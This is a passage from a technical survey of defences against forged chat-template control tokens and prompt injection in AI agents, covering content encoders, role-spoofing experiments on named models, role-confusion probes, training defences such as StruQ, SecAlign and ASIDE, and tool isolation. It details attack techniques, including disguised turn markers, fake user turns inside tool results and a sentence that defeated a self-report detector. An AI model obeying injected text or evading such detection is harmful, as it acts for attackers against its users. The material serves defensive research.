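With the task-only message, deletion worked better than nameless tokenization against forged user turns, mostly because it cut the attack's success rate on Ministral-3-8B from 100 to 7.8 percent. Forged tool results had never worked on that model, but with masking they succeeded 76.7 percent of the time. Perhaps the model treated the placeholder itself as a boundary.

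Deletion also loses its advantage if the attacker misspells the marker, because the filters search for exact markers and leave misspelled ones unchanged. In the same experiment, misspelled markers had the same average success rate with every defence as with no defence.

Filters don't reliably protect against text that merely looks like a boundary, and they damage more content than a content encoder does. An encoder doesn't stop such text either, but it guarantees that the encoded text contains no control tokens.

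### Nameless tokenization step by step

With $E_c$ as the content encoder and $C$ as the set of reserved ids, the guarantee is

$$E_c(t) \cap C = \emptyset \quad \text{for every string } t.$$

To meet this condition, Yang and colleagues remove the added-token table for message text and let the template write its control tokens as ids. The procedure is as follows:

1. Save a copy of the tokenizer, empty its added-token table, and remove the post-processor, which would add control tokens of its own. Load the result as $E_c$.
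2. Render the conversation with the chat template, using a placeholder in place of each message.
3. Cut the rendered string at every marker. The string contains no message text yet, so the template must have written all of these markers. Replace each one with its reserved id.
4. Put the messages back where their placeholders were. Encode each stretch of text between two control tokens with $E_c$, as one piece.
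5. Join the reserved ids and the encoded stretches in their original order.

A control token made this way is called "nameless" because it has an id and a row in the embedding matrix, but no string that an encoder would turn into it. None of the 16,415 altered markers in Yang and colleagues' test produced a reserved id, though the test adds little evidence because the design already rules out that result.

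Step 4 keeps the tokens of harmless text the same as the standard tokenizer's. A template may put a role name and a line break just before the message, and the standard tokenizer could merge that line break with the message's first characters. Encoding the template text and the message together allows the same merge. On the routine tasks without attacks, the procedure produced the same tokens as the standard tokenizer for every prompt and every model.

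The procedure protects only the text that the placeholders replace. Agents often take tool descriptions from outside servers, and the template writes those into the prompt too. If a description contains a marker and has no placeholder, step 3 turns the marker into a reserved id. Tool descriptions therefore need placeholders, as do tool names, the arguments of earlier tool calls and any other field that an outsider can write.

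Some templates also inspect messages, for example to trim spaces or cut out old reasoning. They can't do this when a placeholder stands in for the message, so the program has to do it instead. But the placeholder would also keep a backdoored template from finding a trigger phrase in the user's message. Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

### The source-aware encoder

Zhan and colleagues built a similar defence into their experiments. Their source-aware encoder splits a prompt into trusted and untrusted spans. It encodes the trusted text normally and the untrusted text with a copy of the tokenizer that keeps the pre-tokenizer and merges but doesn't match special tokens. It then joins the resulting lists of ids. Like nameless tokenization, it requires no training and covers markers whose special flag is off.

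The main difference is that Zhan and colleagues cut exactly at the edges of the untrusted text, even if ordinary template text comes next, so no merge can cross the edge. This has little effect on prompt length. In 120 test cases per model, the prompt grew by at most one token on Qwen3-8B and did not grow on Llama-3.1.

llama.cpp documents the same side effect for its labelled template output. Some templates put a space before each message so that the first word can merge with it. The space belongs to the template and the word to the message, so the program encodes them separately. A further limitation is that a template can't build a marker out of brackets and a role name from the request, because the role name counts as input and the result won't work as a control token. That is the safe way to fail.

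Mistral's newer formats avoid the problem because they place a control token directly before and after each user message. Cutting running text in the middle can do more harm. Mistral AI gives the example of a prompt that ends with "https:". The tokenizer encodes the colon as a separate token, a sequence that hardly ever appeared in the model's training data, so the model may not continue with the two slashes.

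The source-aware encoder doesn't change how ordinary data is tokenized. Zhan and colleagues ran it on 545 AgentDojo tool outputs and 17 InjecAgent tool responses without injections, using the tokenizers of three models, and every token stayed the same. They also gave an agent 57 AgentDojo tasks with no attack. It completed 69.0 percent with the encoder and 64.9 percent without it, a difference that is presumably noise. This test could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, so it can't rule out a small drop in performance, but the unchanged tokens are good evidence that there is none.

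### Two versions that fail silently

Zhan and colleagues warn about two obvious ways to build such an encoder, because both appear to work.

One method is to encode untrusted text separately with `split_special_tokens` turned on. This splits the turn markers a developer is likely to try, but not markers whose special flag is off.

The second is to skip the added-token table by calling the byte-pair encoding model inside the tokenizer directly. This also skips the normaliser and the byte-level pre-tokeniser, which the merges depend on, so leading spaces and some accents disappear, and an emoji produces an empty list of tokens. Markers are plain ASCII, so a developer who tests only with markers will see correct results, and the errors will appear later in text from users who write with accents or emoji.

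### When a reserved id is inside the base vocabulary

Emptying the added-token table is enough only if byte-pair encoding can't produce the reserved ids by itself. In most models it can't, because the reserved ids come after those of the base vocabulary. An operator can check this by comparing each reserved id with the size of the base vocabulary.

Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi-K2 is an exception. Zhan and colleagues found that five of its tool markers have ids inside the base vocabulary. Emptying the table does not remove those ids, so nameless tokenization as described above would not protect those markers.

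Their solution uses a diagram that stores all tokenizations of a string, with an arrow for each token. Suppose id 8 ("lower") in the earlier toy vocabulary were a control token. The constrained encoder builds the diagram for the text, deletes every arrow that carries id 8, and takes the shortest remaining path. For "lower", that path is "low" (id 6) followed by "er" (id 7). In a byte-level vocabulary, some path always remains because every byte has its own token.

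On Kimi-K2, the constrained encoder excluded all five ids and reproduced the text exactly. The encoder may change the tokens of harmless text, because the canonical tokenization isn't always the shortest. Zhan and colleagues did not include Kimi-K2 in their test on ordinary tool outputs. A cautious operator could encode each text normally and switch to the constrained encoder only if the result contains a reserved id.

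### Why the string is the wrong place

Once a template has rendered a chat as one string, no later program can distinguish a genuine marker from a forged one. A filter can avoid this problem only by changing the message before rendering, which damages the content.

A program can't encode text safely and then pass the result on as text, because the server would tokenize it again. The safe encoding has to happen in the last component that tokenizes the prompt.

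This leaves an operator with two designs. The serving engine can encode messages safely, as Mistral's library does. Or a program in front of the engine can encode them and send token ids, if only that program can reach the endpoint that accepts them. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recommends its own renderer, which turns messages directly into tokens. An operator should test any such library on text containing control-token markers before relying on it.

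### A tool result from start to finish

Suppose the toy model uses id 900, whose marker is `=TURN=`, to open a turn and id 901 to close one. All ordinary tokens have ids below 900. A weather service returns a record with the text "20 degrees" followed by a disguised `=TURN=` marker, which has full-width equals signs and an escape code for a zero-width space in the middle.

| Step | What the program does | Result |
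|---|---|---|
| 1. Decode | Turns the bytes into characters and the escape code into a real zero-width space | `20 degrees ＝TU` + hidden space + `RN＝` |
| 2. Normalise | Applies NFKC, which changes the equals signs | `20 degrees =TU` + hidden space + `RN=` |
| 3. Check for control characters | Finds the zero-width space and removes it | `20 degrees =TURN=` |
| 4. Encode alone | Uses the content encoder | 310, 45, 29, 512, 28 |
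| 5. Join by ids | Adds the template's ids on both sides | 900, 77, 310, 45, 29, 512, 28, 901, 900, 78 |

In the last row, 77 stands for "tool" and 78 for "assistant". Cleaning rebuilt an exact marker, which a tokenizer with default settings would encode as id 900. The content encoder produces three ordinary tokens instead, so the tool's turn ends where the template ends it.

Each step should happen only once, and nothing should change the text after step 3. If a program decoded the text a second time, a harmless-looking escape code could turn into a control character after the check. A guard model or a person approving the result should get the text as it stands after step 3, since that's what the encoder reads.

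The choice of normalisation depends on the application. NFKC would turn 10² into 102, a serious error in a scientific document. NFC avoids this and is enough if a content encoder follows, because safety then no longer depends on recognising disguised markers. NFKC is still useful for making a separate copy of the text for a word filter to search.

Step 3 covers more than control characters in the strict sense. Tabs and line breaks can stay. The program should replace escape characters, backspaces and stray carriage returns with visible codes, and most applications can remove tag characters. Zero-width characters need more care, because Persian spelling uses one of them inside words and many emoji use another to join their parts. An application that handles Persian or emoji might remove zero-width characters only between Latin letters.

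### Rules for the rest of the system

An encoder doesn't help if callers can bypass it. vLLM's *Security* warns that the server's API key protects only paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`. The `/invocations` path gives access to the same inference functions without a key. The guide lists `/inference/v1/generate` as protected in one place and as a way around the key in another, so operators should test whether it requires the key. The optional gRPC interface has no authentication.

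The guide's main advice is to put a reverse proxy in front of the server and let through only the endpoints that users need. A chat service should block the plain completions endpoint, where the caller can write markers into a raw prompt or send a list of token ids. vLLM can also accept ready-made input vectors, which bypass the tokenizer. Any of these inputs is fine from a trusted program on a private network.

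The model's output should stay in the history as the token ids it generated, as Hugging Face recommends for training. But Hugging Face's procedure for adding a tool result encodes the result through the chat template, which can turn marker text in the result into a reserved id. An operator who uses this procedure should encode the tool result with the content encoder instead.

Some agents rewrite their own history, for example by replacing old turns with a summary to save space. The original token ids no longer apply, and the summary may repeat text from a hostile web page, so the program should encode the summary as untrusted text.

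For models that accept images, the program should count the placeholder tokens in the finished token list, before the engine expands them, and check that the count matches the number of attached files. A mismatch should produce an ordinary error for that request alone. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026) describes how the lack of such a check let a text message crash vLLM's worker. A content encoder already stops typed placeholders, but the count also catches mistakes in the program's own code.

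Operators should pin the exact versions of the tokenizer and template files and store a checksum of each. vLLM caches downloaded tokenizer files and loads cached files without verifying them, so only the server's own account should be able to write to its caches. Templates can also differ without any attack, as vLLM has several for the same Llama model while Hugging Face has one. The reserved ids and the list of markers may be out of date after any change to the tokenizer or template files.

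The log should contain the token ids that reached the model, which vLLM returns when a request enables `return_token_ids`. It should also record the tokenizer version, because the ids can't be reliably decoded without the matching vocabulary. The ids decode to the full conversation, so they need the same access controls as the text.

### Tests before deployment

The tests below adapt the checks that Zhan and colleagues ran on every prompt and the marker tests of Yang and colleagues. The tests should run through the whole serving path, since a library can be safe on its own but unsafe behind a particular server. With vLLM, the returned prompt ids show the result. vLLM also has an endpoint that applies the chat template and returns the ids without running the model, according to the forum thread *Tell me about the current status of the tokenize endpoint in vllm*. The endpoint handles only text,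 so it can't be used to test requests with pictures.

1. **Round trip.** Encode a text with the content encoder, decode the ids, and compare the result with the original. Include leading spaces, accents in both forms, emoji and several scripts. If the tokenizer has its own normaliser, compare with the normalised text. This test exposes the direct call to the byte-pair encoding model.
2. **No reserved ids.** Encode the marker of every control token in the added-token table, including those that the template doesn't use, and check that no reserved id appears. Repeat the test with the marker in a user message, a tool result and a tool description.
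3. **A control for the previous test.** Encode the same markers with the standard tokenizer, which should produce the reserved ids. If it doesn't, the test strings are wrong and the clean result in test 2 means nothing.
4. **Same template tokens.** Render a chat once with a harmless message and once with a message full of markers. The control tokens outside the message should be identical in number and order.
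5. **Altered markers.** Change the capitals, insert spaces and zero-width characters, use full-width characters, apply each normalisation form, and put one marker inside another. Send the results through every cleaning step.
6. **Ordinary traffic.** Take a sample of real messages and tool results without markers and compare their ids with those of the standard tokenizer. Differences should occur only at the edges of a message. If a developer has added ordinary words to the added-token table, emptying the table will split those words, and the content encoder should keep their entries.
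7. **Documents that mention markers.** Give the model a page of documentation about its own chat template and ask it to quote a marker, count the markers and summarise the page. Perfect scores aren't realistic, since the models in Yang and colleagues' probe copied only 74 percent of the blocks correctly with their text intact. A score near zero on copying suggests that a filter is still changing the text or that the markers still reach the model as control tokens.

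## What can an attacker still do when no control token can be forged?

A content encoder keeps reserved ids out of a tool result, so the token ids mark exactly where the result begins and ends. The model can still be wrong about who wrote the text. Edelman and colleagues put a fake continuation of the chat inside tool results. It contained a reply from the model followed by a new request from the user, separated by imitation markers made of ordinary tokens.

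### Passing as the user

The experiment tested this role spoofing on six hosted models, using office tasks from the agent benchmark AgentDojo. Each model got more than 100 random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. A model may refuse a task no matter who asks for it, so in a control condition the real user requested the attacker's task directly.

| Model | Obeys the fake user, relative to the real one | Tool result asks | Real user asks |
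|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Four of the six models followed the fake user's instructions about as often as the real user's. The ratio for Claude Opus 5 is above 100 percent, but the excess is within the margin of error.

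In a second test, the user's and the attacker's tasks came from the same pool of everyday requests, such as forwarding an email. The attack succeeded at least 98.5 percent of the time on each of five models and 72.5 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Edelman and colleagues made the AgentDojo test easier for the attacker by switching off the benchmark's usual escaping of line breaks and similar characters in tool results. With the default format, GPT-5.4 still obeyed the fake user at 86.6 percent of the real user's rate, but the attack didn't work on Claude Opus 5. It worked on Claude Opus 5 again, at 83.6 percent, when the tools returned JSON, another common format, with quotation marks and line breaks escaped. The format of a tool's output therefore affects whether the attack works, but it isn't reliable protection.

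### The encoders' own limits

Both teams that built safe encoders also looked for attacks that get past them. Zhan and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. This attacker used no reserved ids, and its success rate came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the rate against an undefended model, depending on the model. *MetaBreak*, which they cite, also used only ordinary tokens to get past simple filters for special tokens.

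The encoder was much less effective against the adaptive attacker than against respellings chosen in advance. On Seed-OSS-36B, the undefended attack succeeded in 84.8 percent of cases. With the encoder, the best of six respellings chosen in advance succeeded in 33.0 percent, and the adaptive attacker succeeded in 72.6 percent.

Removing the ids can even help an attacker. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, it raised the average success rate of forged system turns from 46.9 to 68.0 percent, though results varied widely between models. Success rose by 27 to 65 points on Ministral-3-8B, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.1-8B, fell by 29 points on Qwen3.8-27B, and hardly changed on GPT-OSS-20B. The system message in these prompts only described the task. Yang and colleagues give no figures for forged system turns with the defensive system message, so it is unclear whether that message would prevent the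 rise.

### Content cues and structure cues

A model can reliably tell who sent a message by finding the most recent genuine control token and reading the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues proved that a transformer with only two layers can follow this rule, but the models they tested often rely on content and structure cues instead. Content cues are the style and meaning of a message. For example, a short request sounds like a user, and a block of structured data looks like a tool result. Structure cues are the markers and role names around a message, including imitations.

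To separate the two, they showed models a conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain phrase was a tool result. In one version, a single message contained text copied from several senders, with no imitation markers. In the other, every message was random web text, so only the imitation markers could mislead the model. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely made mistakes with misleading content but failed on imitation markers, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. The results depended on the wording of the question, so they are weak evidence about how a model behaves in other settings, but they help explain why an attack that imitates both content and structure works on so many models.

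A toy experiment suggests how training could produce this weakness. Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer in three stages:

1. **Pre-training.** Nine in ten conversations had no boundaries at all, and the rest had boundaries written in ordinary tokens.
2. **Instruction tuning.** All boundaries were genuine control tokens.
3. **Adversarial training.** Half of the conversations contained messages that sounded like the wrong sender, and the model learned to respond according to the true one.

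| Test | After instruction tuning | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conversation | Correct | Correct |
| Tool result that sounds like a user | Wrong | Correct |
| Tool result with imitation markers | Correct | Wrong |
| Tool result with both | Wrong | Mostly wrong |

The last training stage taught the model to use structure, but its data contained no imitation markers. On that data, a model that treats every marker as genuine does exactly as well as one that accepts only genuine control tokens, so the training did not favour the second, safe rule.

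Fine-tuning a real model gave a similar result. Qwen3.5-27B initially named the wrong sender in every attacked conversation. After training against misleading content, it was always right on new examples of that kind, but still always wrong when the attack imitated Qwen's own markers. With other imitation markers, it was right 36.2 percent of the time. Training against imitation markers worked on all new imitations, including Qwen's own format, but didn't help with misleading content. Edelman and colleagues don't report training a model on both kinds of attack.

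### Role confusion inside the model

Ye and colleagues looked for the same mistake in models' internal states. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to estimate which role the model assigns to each token from the internal state at that token. The training texts were the same web passages wrapped in each role's markers, so the probe could learn only what the markers change.

Ye and colleagues then wrapped user messages from 200 real conversations as tool results. In all four models tested, the probe still gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88 percent and never gave the tool role more than 20 percent. They call this role confusion, meaning that text that imitates a role gains that role's authority.

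The probe's reading of how closely a command resembled user text also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the command stayed the same and only the text around it varied. The attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the reading was lowest and 70 percent when it was highest. By itself this is only a correlation, since a persuasive framing could raise both the reading and the success rate.

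A different attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, provides better evidence of cause. A model normally relies on its own reasoning. Harmful requests with fake reasoning added succeeded about 60 percent of the time across six models, even when the reasons given were absurd. When another model rewrote the text to keep the argument but remove the reasoning style, the success rate dropped from 61 to 10 percent.

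### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

In 2024, several groups tried to make models rank their inputs by sender. The best known method is the instruction hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues, which OpenAI deployed in GPT-4o mini. The model learns to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool results. Role spoofing exploits this ranking, because text that the model mistakes for the user's gets the user's authority.

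Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, had already proposed a version with two levels, instructions and data. A program removes the reserved markers from the data and places genuine ones around it. The model then trains on ordinary examples mixed with examples that have an extra instruction in the data. If $x$ is an input with such an injection and $y_w$ is the correct response, which ignores it, training minimises

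$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y_w \mid x).$$

On two models with 7 billion parameters, no hand-written attack succeeded more than 2 percent of the time, although some had reached 96 percent before the defence was applied. Attacks optimised using the model's gradients still succeeded 58 and 56 percent of the time on the two models. The quality of ordinary answers stayed the same on one model and fell by about one point on the other.

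*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) points out that this objective rewards the correct response without specifying what to avoid. A model has countless possible responses, so making one more likely doesn't necessarily make the attacker's choice unlikely. SecAlign therefore also trains on the response $y_l$ that obeys the injection, and teaches the model to prefer the correct response $y_w$ to it. After this training, hand-written attacks never succeeded, optimised attacks mostly had success rates below 10 percent, and ordinary performance changed little.

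Those results didn't hold up against stronger attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated StruQ in every case they tried, mostly with text made to look like system instructions. They also raised the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a later version, from 2 to 96 percent on AgentDojo.

Ye and colleagues argue that such defences mostly memorise what attacks look like. Even where memorisation works, it can interfere with legitimate use. For example, a model that treats every request to upload a file as suspect will treat the user's own requests the same way. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) also points out that StruQ requires retraining and a changed interface, which is difficult for customers of a closed model.

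### Labelling every token

A marker labels a message only at its edges, so the model has to carry that information across the text in between. Some researchers instead encode the label in every token's vector. The serving software sets the label according to where each piece of text came from, so an attacker can't change it through the text they write.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) does this by addition. The model normally starts from row $W[t_i]$ of its embedding matrix for token $t_i$. With segment embeddings, it starts from

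$$W[t_i] + S[h_i],$$

where $h_i$ is the number of the sender's role and $S$ is a small table with one learned vector per role. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the method with a second learned table.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a rotation instead. Tokens in instructions keep their normal vectors. For tokens in data, the software splits the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. If the row for "lower" in the toy vocabulary began with 3 and 1, the model would receive 3, 1 in an instruction and −1, 3 in a web page. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what it means.

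Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on ordinary instruction data that contained no attacks. On one benchmark of instructions hidden in text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7 percent with markers alone to 4.9 percent with ASIDE. On another it fell from 45.6 to 28.1 percent, and on a third, where the user is the attacker, the rate didn't change. Segment embeddings did little better than markers on average. ASIDE's labels seem to cause the improvement, because giving the injected text unrotated vectors almost doubled the rate at which the model followed it.

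Edelman and colleagues note that the work on role embeddings didn't test imitation markers. Yang and colleagues tested them on three published versions of one model that differ only in how they separate instructions from data. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the standard tokenizer and the second is for their content encoder.

| Test | Neither method | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
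| Correct answers, no attack | 86.1% | 85.1% / 85.5% | 74.7% |
| Attack success: instruction without markers | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Attack success: misspelled markers | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Attack success: forged user turn | 61.1% / 60.8% | 26.0% / 2.0% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| Attack success: forged system turn | 98.0% / 66.6% | 20.6% / 63.2% | 0.0% |

When Yang and colleagues tested ASIDE on one model, it stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered accuracy on three narrow, ordinary tasks by 11.4 points. Zverev and colleagues had found almost no loss, but they measured the general quality of answers. Anyone considering ASIDE should measure the loss on their own tasks.

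When combined with segment embeddings, the content encoder nearly eliminated forged user turns but tripled the success of forged system turns, so the effects of the two defences aren't additive. Both teams used fixed attacks on single exchanges. StruQ and SecAlign also looked strong on fixed attacks, so ASIDE's near-zero rates need to be tested against an adaptive attacker.

### Probes as an alarm

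The serving software can identify the true sender of every token, and a probe can estimate which sender the model attributes it to. If the two differ, the software can raise an alarm before the agent acts. Ye and colleagues suggested this use, and Edelman and colleagues built such a detector for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B.

The first detection method was to ask the model who had sent each passage. This exposed every attack until the attacker added a sentence about how to answer such questions. Detection then fell to zero on Gemma and to 25 percent on Qwen.

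The probe still caught all of those attacks. Edelman and colleagues trained it on artificial conversations made of random tokens, so that it could learn the structure of a chat but no typical content. In a broader test, it detected more than 99 percent of successful attacks at a threshold that caused no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs and conversations. The true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 700, and a busy service may handle thousands of tool results an hour.

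The probe also misses cases where a model obeys an instruction while correctly identifying it as tool text, because the perceived role matches the real one. Edelman and colleagues didn't report a test with attackers who optimise their text against the probe. Only someone with access to the model's internal states can run it, which excludes customers of hosted models. Model providers can use probes themselves, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5 describes probes that flag injected instructions.

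### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Perfect prevention may be impossible inside an ordinary model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that prevention can't be guaranteed in models that represent instructions and data in the same vector space without an enforced separation. The proof doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed.

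System-level isolation is based on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes the aim of such designs as containing the consequences of an injection instead of preventing it. Ordinary software outside the model controls what untrusted text may influence, and it can use its own record of where the text came from.

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up Saturday's weather and email it to Anna. A planner that sees only this request can fix the steps in advance: call the weather service, write a summary, and send it to Anna. A model without access to any tools then reads the weather record and writes the summary. If the record contains an order to forward the user's inbox, the model may treat it as an instruction, but the plan has no step that forwards anything. An attacker who controls the record can still change what the email says, but can't change who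 receives it.

*CARI* (2026) lists several systems built on related ideas. CaMeL separates data flow from control flow, as in the example. FIDES attaches security labels to data and enforces rules about where that data may go. Progent lets a developer program which tools an agent may use and how. IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions in separate contexts.

These rules are useful to operators because they don't depend on the model's judgement of who is speaking. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly distinguishes role labels and delimiters, which are good practice but not a hard boundary, from an external policy engine, which can decide which content may authorise an action. However, the rules depend on accurate records. If the software treats a tool description from an outside server as trusted, an attacker can write instructions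 there.

Isolated content can still be false. The weather service can report sunshine during a storm, or get the summary to recommend its umbrella shop. Isolation also restricts useful work. If a user asks an agent to carry out whatever a colleague's email requests, a plan made before reading the email can't contain the right steps. The software has to refuse, allow only a short list of harmless actions, or ask the user to approve each action. Approval helps only if the screen shows the actual tool call and its arguments, because a manipulated model's description of the action may be wrong.
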